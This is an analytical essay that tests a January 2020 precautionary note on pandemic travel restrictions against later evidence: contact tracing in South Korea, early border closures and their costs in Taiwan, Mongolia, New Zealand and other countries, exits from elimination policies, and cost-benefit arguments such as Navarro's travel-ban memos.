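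The claim holds for the direction of the effect but not for its size. How much a government must reduce contact depends on R0, so a government that trusted the lower end of the January estimates would have done far too little. The benefit of a travel limit depends on the doubling time and on how many infected people are already in the country, and officials had poor estimates of both in January. If the virus is already spreading undetected, even a 90% cut in arrivals may achieve almost nothing. The effect of reducing connectivity is therefore quite sensitive to errors about the pathogen, though an error is more likely to make the policy insufficient than harmful.

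The word "only" is also too strong. Quarantining all arrivals requires an upper limit on the incubation period, but no test or symptoms. Better ventilation and masks reduce airborne transmission whatever the fatality rate is. Before the pandemic, Bar-Yam's own institute, NECSI, recommended travel restrictions "or careful monitoring of travelers" for the length of the incubation period in its summary of work on the West African Ebola epidemic. It also reported that screening whole neighbourhoods for illness worked in simulations even when only half the residents complied, and that travel limits could make up for lower compliance. These findings support combining several imperfect measures, which is safer than relying on one when little is known.

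### Tracing and isolation in South Korea

According to the note, mass infection rapidly overwhelms contact tracing, so tracing "cannot be relied upon to stop a pandemic". Arithmetic supports the first claim. Suppose health officials can trace the contacts of 100 new patients a day, and an outbreak starts at one new patient a day and doubles every three days. The tracers fall behind after 20 days. Hiring ten times as many tracers would delay that by ten days, as would cutting infected arrivals by 90%. Britain stopped tracing contacts in the community on 12 March, when cases were rising too fast.

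South Korea is the best test of what cutting travel achieved. On 18 February officials confirmed that a member of the Shincheonji church in the city of Daegu was infected, and an outbreak in the congregation soon made South Korea's epidemic the largest outside China. Daily cases reached 909 on 29 February, then fell below 100 by the middle of March and to around ten by late April. The government had barred arrivals only from Hubei and never ordered a national lockdown. By the end of the year South Korea had recorded about 900 deaths in a population of 52 million.

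Tracing on this scale took a lot of work. In *Contact Tracing during Coronavirus Disease Outbreak, South Korea, 2020*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2020) analysed 59,073 contacts of 5,706 patients, or about ten for each patient. At that rate, investigators would have had to find more than 9,000 contacts for the 909 patients confirmed on 29 February. In the study, 11.8% of contacts who lived with a patient had the virus, compared with 1.9% of other contacts. Investigators could use phone location and card payment records under laws passed after South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease.

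The uneven spread that Norman and colleagues saw as a reason for pessimism made this work easier. About half of the first wave came from a single church, and officials could test people on its membership list without reconstructing who had infected whom. When a few events cause most infections, a small staff can trace much of an outbreak by finding those events.

Schools stayed closed, Daegu's residents largely stayed at home, and the government ran a distancing campaign, so we can't conclude that tracing alone stopped the epidemic. The measures multiply each other's effects. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and tracing prevents 40% of onward infections. The reproduction number falls to 1.5, so cases still grow, but people have to cut their remaining contacts by only a third to bring the reproduction number down to 1. Without tracing, they would have to cut them by 60%. This also explains why Lai and colleagues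 found the largest effect when China used all its measures together. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 infection in China*, likewise concluded that social distancing combined with finding and isolating patients and their contacts could contain the virus.

South Korea also had advantages that few countries shared, including a test in wide use within weeks of the first case and recent experience of a similar disease. The note's warning was sound advice for a typical European government in late January, with few tests and without South Korea's powers, but it was wrong as a general statement about what tracing can do. South Korea recovered from 909 recorded cases a day, which is close to what most people at the time would have called mass infection.

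Contact tracing and travel restrictions also depend on each other more than the note implies. Restrictions delay the point at which tracers can no longer keep up with cases, and tracing gives a government a useful way to use the extra time. In January WHO relied on tracing and Norman and colleagues on restrictions, but the evidence from 2020 favours doing both at once, as early as possible.

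## Countries that closed early, and what it cost

"It will cost something to reduce mobility in the short term," Norman and colleagues wrote, but failing to do so "will eventually cost everything". Several governments restricted travel early and strictly, and some kept the virus out for a year or more. Their records help test the first claim by giving a rough idea of how large the cost was, how long it lasted and what the restrictions achieved. They cannot settle the second claim, because they cover only one pandemic.

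### The countries that came closest to the note's advice

The table covers six of these countries, with the United States for comparison. Deaths are officially reported COVID-19 deaths, and all figures are rounded.

| | Closed to nearly all foreigners | First sustained spread after closing | Deaths per million by end of 2020 | Deaths per million by end of 2022 | GDP in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
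| Mongolia | 10 March 2020 | November 2020 | 0 | 650 | −5% |
| Taiwan | 19 March 2020 | May 2021 | under 1 | 650 | +3% |
| Vietnam | 22 March 2020 | April 2021 | under 1 | 440 | +3% |
| Samoa | March 2020 | March 2022 | 0 | 130 | −3% |
| New Zealand | 19 March 2020 | August 2021 | 5 | 500 | −1% |
| Australia | 20 March 2020 | July 2020 (Melbourne), then June 2021 | 35 | 700 | −2% |
| United States | never | from the start | 1,100 | 3,300 | −2% |

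Mongolia, a landlocked country of 3.3 million people between China and Russia, was among the quickest to act. *An approach to assess the impact of measures mitigating burden* (Kozhekenova, Glushkova and colleagues, 2026) dates its first travel limits to early January 2020 and its state of emergency to 12 February. After the border closed in March, every arriving traveller went into supervised quarantine, according to *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in Mongolia*. On 10 November, more than nine months after the note, laboratories confirmed the first infection caught inside the country, according to *Estimating Asymptomatic and Symptomatic Transmission of the COVID‐19 First Few Cases*. Mongolia recorded no COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and *The mortality burden related to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021* reports fewer deaths from all causes that year than expected.

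Taiwan has the best record of the six. Its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and it barred visitors from mainland China in early February. It later went 253 days without a locally acquired case. Vietnam halted flights from China on 1 February and reported 35 deaths in 2020, in a population of nearly 100 million.

Australia and New Zealand are a weaker test of the note's timing. They barred most foreign travellers from mainland China in the first days of February, at almost the same time as the United States. Unlike the United States, they closed to almost everyone in March and quarantined returning citizens for 14 days. By then, nearly eight weeks after the note, the virus was already spreading locally, so New Zealand needed seven weeks of strict national restrictions to eliminate it. Taiwan had acted earlier and needed no such restrictions.

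The Pacific island countries of Samoa, Tonga, Kiribati and the Marshall Islands were among the places that kept the virus out longest, with no community spread until 2022. Kiribati's outbreak began after its first international passenger flight in ten months, when about two-thirds of the 54 people on board were found to be infected.

### How much of the result came from closing borders

The broadest comparison is *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which covers 193 countries in 2020 and 2021. In five places with an explicit policy of excluding or eliminating the virus (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan), age-adjusted deaths were on average 2.1 per 100,000 below the normal level. In the other 188, they were 166.5 per 100,000 above it.

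The gap is very large, but the group is small and its membership is debatable. Boyd and colleagues left out Japan and South Korea, which other researchers had counted as eliminating the virus, because neither government had clearly set out to do so. The comparison group includes Mongolia, Vietnam and Samoa, along with any governments that tried to keep the virus out and failed within weeks, though some of those attempts may have been forgotten. The data end in December 2021, before most of the five countries had let the virus in.

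Geography explains part of the gap. Excess deaths averaged 64.8 per 100,000 in island countries and 194.3 elsewhere, although similar shares of each group closed their borders to all foreign arrivals at some point (81% and 83%). Among island countries, longer closures were associated with fewer excess deaths (a correlation of −0.62), and the length of closure accounted for about 39% of the variation. Boyd and colleagues found no such link in countries with land borders. The link among islands weakened when they adjusted for government corruption, though that analysis used a smaller sample.

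Closing the border seems to have helped most where a government had few entry points to guard and officials who could run a quarantine. Countries did not have to be islands to benefit, as Mongolia and Vietnam show, though Mongolia is thinly populated and has few border crossings. Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore also had recent experience of SARS, and Boyd and colleagues attribute part of the speed of Taiwan's and Singapore's responses to systems built before the pandemic. Age also affects the raw death counts, since people over 65 make up about one in 20 Mongolians and Samoans but about one in six Australians and New Zealanders.

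Luck also contributed. If each infected arrival has a 20% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, as in the earlier example, a country with five infected arrivals has a 33% chance of escaping one. Among 30 such countries with identical policies, about ten would look like early successes. Luck can explain a February without an outbreak, but it cannot explain Taiwan's 253 days or Samoa's two years without local spread, when infected people kept arriving or trying to arrive.

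### What the restrictions cost

The figures do not show that strict closures wrecked economies. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent relationship between border restrictions and economic growth. *The impact of government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic on GDP growth* covers 44 countries, where the change in output in 2020 ranged from a fall of 11.0% in Spain to a rise of 2.3% in China. The United States economy shrank about as much as Australia's, but the country had some 30 times as many deaths per person that year. Government spending, the mix of industries and the behaviour of frightened customers also affected output, which makes it hard to compare countries.

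In July 2020, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo objected to counting the cost of the response but not the cost of the disease, and pointed out that restaurants in Sweden had lost many of their customers without a lockdown. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares a closed country with the same country in 2019, when it should be compared with the same country open to the virus.

Economies that depended on visitors suffered severe damage. Fiji's output fell by about 17% in 2020, and Samoa's fell by a further 7% in 2021. Much of this would have happened even if these countries had kept their airports open and let in the virus, because Australians and New Zealanders could not travel and few people elsewhere wanted to.

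New Zealand also spent heavily to support people through the pandemic. Its COVID-19 response fund came to NZ$60 billion, nearly NZ$12,000 per person. The country's Royal Commission found that about half of it went to things unrelated to the pandemic, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026). The commission also concluded that government spending and loose monetary policy had together stimulated the economy more, and for longer, than it needed, and took the surge in house prices as a sign of this. These costs came from how the government paid for the restrictions, and a more careful government could have avoided some of them.

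Schools closed in nearly every country, including most of those that let the virus spread, so it is hard to say how much schooling students lost because their country closed early. In the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds, average mathematics scores across member countries fell by 15 points between 2018 and 2022, or about three-quarters of a year of learning. Scores fell by 15 points in New Zealand and 4 in Australia, and rose by 16 in Taiwan. If anything, countries that kept infections low could keep their classrooms open longer.

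The harms that fell more heavily on these countries than on others came from closing the border, and GDP does not measure them. At times about 40,000 Australians abroad were registered as wanting to come home. The *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2024), from Australia's official inquiry, concluded that people overseas had waited too long for help at the start of the crisis. In September 2021, more than 30,000 people queued online for about 3,200 rooms in New Zealand's quarantine hotels, which citizens needed to enter their own country. The New Zealand commission's first report also found a significant human toll on people kept apart from their families while sick or dying, according to RNZ's *Government releases first Royal Commission Covid-19 report* (2024).

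The same commission also found delays in medical treatment and declines in cancer screening and childhood immunisation. The share of New Zealand two-year-olds with all their vaccinations fell from about nine in ten before the pandemic to just over eight in ten by 2023. Countries with overwhelmed hospitals also cancelled operations and screening, often on a larger scale, so closing early accounts for only part of the decline in care.

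### What has to change before reopening

Keeping a virus out for two years, like a shorter delay, saves lives only if something changes before the virus arrives. That can be a better treatment, a milder strain, more hospital beds or, as in 2021, a vaccine.

Suppose a country of five million people reopens, 80% of them catch the virus, and it kills 0.7% of those infected who have no vaccine. Suppose also that vaccination cuts a person's risk of death by 90%. If v is the share of people vaccinated before reopening, the number of deaths is

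5,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.007 × (1 − 0.9v) = 28,000 × (1 − 0.9v)

| Vaccinated before reopening | Deaths after reopening |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28,000 |
| 60% | 12,900 |
| 80% | 7,800 |
| 90% | 5,300 |
| 95% | 4,100 |

In this example, waiting for vaccination coverage to rise from 60% to 80% saves about 5,000 lives, while waiting for it to rise from 90% to 95% saves about 1,300 and may take just as long, because the last people are the hardest to persuade. A month of restrictions is roughly the same burden at either stage, or a greater one at the later stage if people are tired of them. The case for keeping restrictions is therefore strong in the middle of a vaccination campaign and weakens towards its end.

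Mass vaccination began in Singapore in January 2021, in Australia, New Zealand and Mongolia in February, and in Taiwan in March. Each government then had to decide how long to wait before reopening, and their choices varied widely.

Mongolia lifted restrictions on 23 February 2021, the day its vaccination campaign began, to help the economy recover. By then it had been through most of its lockdowns. *Patterns of emergency dispatch calls and their changes during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts four strict ones between November 2020 and April 2021, totalling 78 days. The virus spread widely that spring and summer, while presidential candidates held rallies and vaccination was still under way. By 7 July, 55% of the population was fully vaccinated. Dorjdagva, Batbaatar and Kauhanen (2022), in *Early Lift of Restrictions in Mongolia During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, count 2,105 deaths by March 2022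 and attribute them partly to the early lifting of restrictions.

Kozhekenova and colleagues compared Mongolia with two Central Asian countries that had never kept the virus out. In 2021 Mongolia had the highest age-adjusted Covid-19 death rate of the three, at 91.5 per 100,000 men, against 87.3 in Kazakhstan and 40.8 in Kyrgyzstan. For 2020 and 2021 combined, the rates for men were about 92 in Mongolia, 112 in Kazakhstan and 87 in Kyrgyzstan. By these official figures, Mongolia gained very little from giving up a year of normal life. The figures probably understate its advantage, however, because its reported deaths in 2021 roughly matched its excess deaths, while excess deaths in other Central Asian countries were considerably higher than reported deaths.

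New Zealand kept its elimination policy until December 2021 and moved to living with the virus in February 2022, by which time most adults had been vaccinated and the less severe Omicron strain had replaced Delta. PHCC, a public health centre at the University of Otago, cites a modelled estimate that vaccines saved 6,650 lives there between January 2022 and June 2023. In *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned estimates the total toll since 2020 at 5,500 deaths. This is about one inhabitant in 950, compared with one person in 350 for the world's excess deaths through 2023, even though New Zealand's population is older than the world's. Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, in *Covid-19 Inquiry*, cite an analysis in which mortality in both New Zealand and Australia stayed low over the five years to 2024. But Australia had about 20,000 more deaths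 than expected in 2022, its first full year of reopening, so some deaths had only been postponed.

The Delta variant broke through Vietnam's controls in the spring of 2021, when hardly anyone there had been vaccinated, and the country reported more than 30,000 Covid deaths by the end of the year. A government that relies on keeping a virus out leaves its population vulnerable until vaccines arrive.

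### China's exit

China kept its elimination policy longer than any other large country and ended it the most abruptly. In 2022 it was still trying to eliminate every outbreak, although Omicron spread far more easily than the strain it had stopped in Wuhan. Shanghai, a city of 25 million, spent about two months in lockdown that spring. The national economy grew by only 3% over the year, below the government's target of around 5.5%. Protests against the controls broke out in several cities in late November, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the controls.

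Within weeks the virus had infected most of the population. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, but most independent estimates for that winter are between one and two million. China had used the time it gained to vaccinate people for about two years, but in November only about 40% of those over 80 had received a booster, which left the people most likely to die less protected than the young and middle-aged.

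Even so, one to two million deaths in a population of 1.4 billion is between 70 and 140 per 100,000, while the United States had reported about 330 per 100,000 by then. Keeping the virus out until vaccines existed probably saved several million Chinese lives, and the year of lockdowns that followed saved far fewer, because the government did not use it to vaccinate the old. Pueyo similarly argues in *What Most People Still Get Wrong About COVID Management* that trying to stop every infection made sense before vaccines but little sense afterwards, when the virus was everywhere and could not be kept out for decades.

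Pueyo adds that a few months of strict control early on also gave researchers time to learn about the virus, which is the benefit closest to the note's argument. In March 2020 nobody could rule out a fatality rate of 5%, or a second infection worse than the first. He thinks researchers had learned a lot by April or May 2020, after which lockdowns were much less valuable as a way to gain knowledge. By this measure, the note's argument from uncertainty applied for a few months.

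### What the official inquiries concluded

The panel for Australia's Covid inquiry thought the precautionary principle was right at the start of the pandemic, when nobody knew which treatments worked or whether a vaccine was possible. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary, ministers showed courageous leadership and acted consistently with that principle. Crowley (2024) reports in *Review of Covid response finds Australians unlikely to accept lockdowns again* that the death toll would have been several times larger without their early decisions.

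The same panel criticised governments for applying the principle for too long. It wanted them to move from fast action without evidence to decisions based on measured risk, and found that parts of the response never did. In those parts, governments kept a very low tolerance for new cases, with what the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called "inadequate consideration of the broader health, economic and societal impacts". Part of the difficulty was that modellers lacked local data and had to rely on figures from other countries, where the epidemic had taken a different course.

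According to Jackson (2024), the inquiry also warned that Australians would probably not cooperate so readily again. If so, the long restrictions reduced the willingness to comply that the next early restriction will need. *Addressing misdiagnoses and gaps in Australia’s COVID-19 inquiry*, published in Pearls and Irritations, disputes this finding, objecting that the panel relied on what people remembered feeling, whereas opinion polls at the time showed that the public was generally satisfied.

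New Zealand's Royal Commission reported in two phases, in November 2024 and March 2026, with the second covering February 2021 to October 2022. Its commissioners regard the initial response as a success that saved many lives, and conclude that the country spent less time in lockdown than many others. They mainly criticise the government for adapting too slowly to the later variants.

New Zealand's Covid-19 inquiry looked most closely at the Auckland lockdown, which lasted 107 days, from 17 August to 2 December 2021. The government began it to eliminate an outbreak of Delta, and for weeks had no other plan ready if elimination failed. The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns* quotes the commission's explanation from its first report: "Everyone was on the dance floor and there was no one on the balcony". According to NZ Herald, ministers knew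 that public support for long lockdowns was fading but saw no workable alternative. The Spinoff reports, from the inquiry's first phase, that they were also reluctant to announce that elimination was over because they expected a public outcry when the virus became established.

The commissioners thought the restrictions could have been lighter for perhaps four to six weeks in October and November, and that this would have mattered a great deal to some people and businesses. But they also thought that ministers with a better process might have made much the same decisions. Politicians have described the findings less carefully. The health minister, Simeon Brown, whose party was in opposition at the time, said the report confirmed that the previous government had kept Auckland closed for longer than necessary. Chris Hipkins, who had been the minister responsible, said it confirmed that the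 decisions were considered and appropriate.

Vaccine mandates, which the government used to help the country reopen, affected some people for longer than the lockdowns did. By July 2024 almost 25% of education workers who had declined vaccination were out of work, compared with 11% of those vaccinated early, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Ministers had assumed that people would return to their jobs once the mandates ended, but nobody checked whether they did.

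### Whether early closure prevents lockdowns or prolongs them

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo call lockdowns "drastic shotgun measures" and write that they are a consequence of failing to quarantine travellers and monitor borders early. In their view, lockdowns can help for a short time at the very start of an outbreak, but they do lasting damage and restrict personal freedom too much. They add that the January note was meant to reduce the economic harm of the pandemic.

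Critics expect early closure to lead to the long restrictions it was supposed to make unnecessary. They argue that a country that keeps the virus out has a population with no immunity, so a single leak could start a full epidemic, and the government has to lock down again to prevent one. Reopening would bring the deaths the government has promised to prevent, and those deaths become harder to accept with each month of success.

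Taiwan's experience supports Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, while Auckland's supports their critics. Both results can be explained by how often the virus escapes from quarantine and how long each outbreak takes to stop. If it escapes once every six months and officials need four weeks of lockdown to eliminate it, people spend about 15% of their time in lockdown. If a more contagious variant escapes twice as often and takes twice as long to stop, they spend eight weeks in every 13 in lockdown, or 62%. The same policy can therefore be worthwhile in 2020 and intolerable in 2021, and a government that judges it by its past results will notice the change too late.

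Countries that quarantined arrivals early still needed lockdowns. Mongolia quarantined every arrival for eight months and had four lockdowns. Boyd and colleagues note repeated failures in Australia's and New Zealand's quarantine hotels. Auckland spent more than six months in lockdown in total, according to Scoop's *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report*. Early closure did keep most lockdowns short and local until Delta arrived. PHCC reports that New Zealand's average level of restriction in 2020 and 2021 was lower than in most countries that let the virus circulate.

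Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo offer the quarantine stations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as a model. On the border between the Habsburg and Ottoman empires, ordinary travellers waited nine days and merchants fifteen, even when no disease threatened, and trade adapted. But this restriction was permanent, while Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb called for a temporary one. Quarantine was also easier to bear when journeys already took weeks. Today a two-week quarantine triples the length of a one-week trip, which for most travellers amounts to closing the border.

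### Ending a precaution

The note gives no rule for lifting restrictions, and its reasoning makes one hard to find. If a small chance of ruin justifies closing the border, a small chance of a much worse variant justifies keeping it closed. The authors considered a version of this problem in July 2020 and said that the tail of the risk does not get thinner as people learn more about a disease. They accepted that the expected scale may change, but compared relaxing for that reason to cutting back on aircraft safety because no planes had crashed lately.

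The comparison suits light measures that can last indefinitely, such as monitoring arrivals or wearing masks in hospitals, but not measures that keep families apart. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb want lockdowns to be temporary, so they need a reason to end them that does not depend on the risk having gone away. The only one is that the restrictions now do more harm than they are likely to prevent, and the argument from ruin was supposed to make weighing the two harms unnecessary.

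In September 2021, six weeks into an Auckland lockdown that would last another nine, the New Zealand doctor Alex Kazemi applied the January 2020 note to his own country. Kazemi (2021), in *In the face of a pandemic, in a storm of uncertainty*, compared precaution to braking for a large obstacle in the road, which does not stop a driver from moving off again. He wrote that vaccines, masks and better knowledge would let people proceed with caution, but he did not say when.

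The New Zealand commissioners wrote that elimination policies can prevent large numbers of deaths in a severe pandemic, "but they are difficult to exit". They want governments to present such a policy as temporary from the first day and to give up control over when it is reviewed. For example, a law could require ministers to report regularly to Parliament on whether the policy is still appropriate, or an independent board could publish its own assessments.

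A government that closed its borders in January 2020 could not have promised a date for reopening, because it did not know whether a vaccine would ever exist. It could have set dates for deciding whether to keep them closed, and said in advance what evidence about the fatality rate, treatments or vaccines would change its decision. Such a rule would have been compatible with everything Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb asked for.

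## Whether ordinary cost-benefit reasoning gave the same advice

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb told governments not to use cost-benefit analysis against a risk of ruin, but in this outbreak it would probably have supported early action too. Three days after the date of their note, a White House economist compared the cost of a travel ban with the cost of a pandemic and recommended imposing the ban immediately.

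### The rule and the January figures

Let q be the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe and L the loss if it does. Let C be the cost of acting now and e the share of the loss that acting would avert. Acting lowers the expected loss by q × e × L, so it pays when

q × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the smallest chance of catastrophe at which acting still pays:

q > C / (e × L)

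This form is easier to use in the first weeks of an outbreak, because officials only have to judge whether q is above the threshold rather than estimate it exactly.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers had published an estimate of L before the new virus was known, in *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation* (2019). The Council counted four influenza pandemics in the previous hundred years and inferred a 4% chance of one in any given year. It put the damage to the United States at between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion, with more than half a million deaths in the worst scenario. It then applied ordinary expected-value reasoning. A vaccine available at the start of a pandemic would save about $730 billion, so at a 4% yearly chance it was worth $29 billion a year.

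The same council estimated in January 2020 that stopping travel from China would cost $2.9 billion a month. The table gives the threshold for q when L is $3.8 trillion. The last row shows a hypothetical month-long national shutdown that costs a tenth of that month's American output, or about $180 billion.

| Measure | Averts all of the loss | Averts half | Averts 10% | Averts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
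| Travel ban for one month, $2.9bn | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Travel ban for a year, $34.6bn | 0.9% | 1.8% | 9% | 91% |
| National shutdown for one month, $180bn | 5% | 9% | 47% | never pays |

Nobody knew q on 26 January, but it was hard to argue for a very low figure. Even the bottom of WHO's range for R0 was above 1, so the virus would keep spreading unless something stopped it. Neither SARS nor MERS had become a pandemic, but two precedents are far too few to put the chance below 1%. At a 10% chance, a one-month travel ban would have been worthwhile even if it averted only 1% of the loss. A national shutdown would have had to avert almost half the loss to be worthwhile, which was unlikely in a country with a handful of known cases and little transmission to suppress.

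So the rule favours cheap border measures in January and leaves expensive ones for later. WHO's objections to travel limits that month were also about harms, such as disrupted medical supplies, but cost-benefit reasoning has to weigh those harms against the benefits of the limits.

### Peter Navarro's memo

Peter Navarro was President Trump's trade adviser and a long-standing critic of China. On 29 January 2020 he sent the National Security Council a memo with the subject line "Impose Travel Ban on China?" The memo opened by arguing that if the chance of a pandemic was above "roughly 1%", an immediate ban was the "clear dominant strategy", according to a New York Times report republished by NZ Herald.

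Axios' *Navarro memos warning of mass coronavirus death circulated in January* (2020) gives the main figures. Navarro compared two policies, "Aggressive Containment versus No Containment":

| | No pandemic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Travel ban | $2.9bn for each month it lasts | $34.6bn, if it lasts 12 months |
| No containment | nothing | up to $5.7 trillion and 543,000 American deaths |

He thought the outbreak was unlikely to resemble seasonal flu if the virus entered the population in large numbers. He based this on early estimates of how easily the virus spread and on the history of influenza pandemics, which he considered enough by itself to justify aggressive action.

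In game theory, a strategy is dominant if it is the best choice whatever happens. The ban is not dominant, because doing nothing is cheaper if no pandemic comes. Navarro was comparing expected costs, and his threshold follows from that comparison. *Trump Trade Advisor's Memos*, a report in the partisan magazine The New American that quotes the memo at length, says he put the loss from a pandemic at between $3.8 and $5.7 trillion. Dividing the $34.6 billion cost of a year-long ban by those figures gives thresholds of 0.9% and 0.6%. If the government can lift the ban after a month once the alarm proves false, it pays for a full year only when there is a pandemic, and the threshold for a $3.8 trillion loss falls to 0.08%.

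These thresholds depend on e being 100%, meaning a ban on travel from one country would keep the pandemic out altogether. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, disagreed with Navarro on this point, arguing that such bans only delay the spread of a virus. By 29 January, as Axios pointed out, 15 countries had confirmed cases, so infected people could reach the United States by many routes.

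The Council of Economic Advisers' influenza study estimates that in an average pandemic, each week of delay in a vaccine costs $41 billion during the first 12 weeks and $20 billion during the next 12. Delaying the epidemic by a week should be worth about as much as getting the vaccine a week sooner. If a ban delays the epidemic by one week, valued at the higher rate, a one-month ban is worth its cost when q is above 7%, but a year-long ban is worth its cost only when q is above 84%. After 39 weeks, further delay of the vaccine costs nothing because the outbreak is over in the council's scenarios. Nobody in January 2020 could count on a coronavirus vaccine within 39 weeks, so by this method a delay used only to wait for a vaccine had no value.

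That is a harsher verdict on travel bans than most of their opponents reached, but it shows the weakness in Navarro's calculation, which assumed that the ban would work. His estimate of the loss was reasonable, and his threshold for q was, if anything, easy to meet.

One senior official also told Axios that the memo looked like an alarmist attempt to promote Navarro's anti-China agenda while presenting "an artificially limited range of policy options". Navarro's motives don't affect the arithmetic, but the complaint about the options was fair. He could have compared the ban with quarantine for arrivals from every country, wider testing, or a combination of these. Some White House aides also thought a 12-month ban was unsustainable.

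Trump restricted travel from China at the end of January, with the exemptions already described. He later told reporters that he "didn't see" the memos but had done "more or less" what Navarro suggested, according to a second Axios report (2020). *The "Red Dawn" Group*, a web page that reposts press findings on the American response, states that Trump was told about the January memo at the time.

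In a second memo, on 23 February, Navarro warned that the virus could infect as many as 100 million Americans and kill one to two million. He asked for at least $3 billion for protective equipment, treatments and vaccines. If that money averted only 1% of a $3.8 trillion loss, it was worth spending at any q above 8%. The United States had reported about 1.1 million deaths by the end of 2022, which was twice the worst case in Navarro's first memo and within the range in his second. Both estimates were rough but accurate enough for the decisions he wanted.

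### Others who warned early

Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, reached a similar conclusion without putting a price on anything. FactCheck.org's *Kudlow's Claim About COVID-19 Spread* (2020) reproduces an email he sent to colleagues in the administration on 28 January. Mecher did not know what share of cases China was detecting, so he tried three assumptions. If the share was the same as in the first wave of the 2009 swine flu, the virus spread nearly as easily as flu and was almost as deadly as a severe flu pandemic. If the share was larger, the virus spread less easily but was as deadly as the 1918 influenza. If it was smaller, the virus was more contagious than flu. "Any way you cut it, this is going to be bad," he wrote, and he urged closing schools and universities.

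Mecher saw a trade-off that Norman and colleagues missed. Allowing for undetected infections raises the estimate of how contagious a virus is but lowers the estimate of how deadly it is. His conclusion still held because all three combinations of contagiousness and deadliness were dangerous.

He also treated China's behaviour as evidence. The projected size of the outbreak seemed hard to believe, but China's measures reminded him of Philadelphia in 1918, so he thought the projections might be right. This inference was sensible, since a government rarely closes a city of 11 million people over a minor illness. It was not proof, because governments can overreact, and the Chinese authorities could have been as uncertain as everyone else. The National Security Council office that tracked pandemics had received intelligence in early January predicting that the virus would reach the United States.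 According to *The "Red Dawn" Group*, within weeks the office was raising options such as keeping Americans home from work and shutting down cities the size of Chicago.

Epidemiologists mostly reasoned from how fast the epidemic was growing. On 14 February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the Wall Street Journal that a pandemic was likely and that it would probably infect 40% to 70% of the world's people within a year. In March he told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that people should worry about "the situation four weeks from now, not the situation now". On its worst day, about three and a half to four weeks after it locked down, Wuhan had as many critically ill patients per adult as the United States had intensive care beds per adult. Guangzhou acted at an earlier stage of its epidemic, and its peak was a hundredth as high. At a press conference on 11 March, published by the Harvard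 T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2020), Lipsitch argued that every place in the United States either had many known cases or had not looked for them, and that both should act immediately.

Larry Kudlow, Trump's chief economic adviser, made the mistake that Lipsitch was warning about. On 25 February he said that the United States had contained the virus "pretty close to airtight", and he later defended the claim by saying that there had been only 40 or 50 cases at the time. By 4 May the country had more than 67,000 deaths. The number of known cases reflected only past infections, and with little testing it was a poor measure even of those.

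In April 2020, the computer scientist Boaz Barak reviewed who had been right about the virus. Writing on the blog Windows on Theory, he went through what several people and institutions had posted on Twitter between 1 January and 14 February. He compared Imperial College's epidemic researchers with Robin Hanson, an economist known for unorthodox views. The Imperial researchers had estimated R0 at 2.6 by 25 January. Hanson correctly predicted in early February that the virus would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in Hanson's posts before 13 February that readers could not have got from the experts. Barak also found that the columnist Ross Douthat, who had argued that the crisis had no experts, had not tweeted about the virus in those six weeks.

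The sample is tiny, as Barak admits, and he chose it himself. But it fits the other evidence that the experts who modelled the epidemic raised the alarm early and the agencies that advised governments took longer to change their advice. When a reader of the blog praised Taleb as the most accurate, someone replied in the comments, complaining that the January note was "almost detail free" and could have been about SARS or swine flu. Norman and colleagues might have accepted this description, since they meant the argument to cover any such pathogen.

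Aaronson (2020), in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, was much harder on the authorities and on himself. When a friend asked him about the virus on 4 February, he replied that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the outbreak was worth watching. By late February he accepted that millions might die, but he took several more weeks to act as if he believed it. He now recommended listening to contrarians with good judgement. A reader objected that some people will always guess right by luck, and that Aaronson had not counted the contrarians who were wrong. Aaronson answered that being right should still raise our trust in someone, especially if they were right for the right reasons. That is true, but a fair test of how much it should raise our trust would need to include the same people's other warnings.

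Another reader described the failure more exactly. On 9 March he estimated that everyone in the United States would catch the virus and that 1% would die, about three million people. This sounded crazy to him, so he divided by a hundred and published a guess of 30,000. His first estimate was too high, but he rejected it because of how it sounded and didn't replace it with a better one.

In April 2020, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* that nobody needed to be certain of a pandemic in February, since even a 10% chance of one was a good reason to prepare. He thought too many people had treated the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. On this account, people failed to apply expected value, and the remedy is to use cost-benefit reasoning properly.

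### Ioannidis and Lipsitch on acting without data

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for exposing weak medical research, published the best-known case for caution about restrictions, *A fiasco in the making*, on 17 March 2020. By then many countries were closing schools and workplaces, so he was objecting to far more expensive measures than the early limits in the January note. Ioannidis (2020) called the data "utterly unreliable". Nobody knew whether there were three times as many infections as officials had counted, or 300 times as many.

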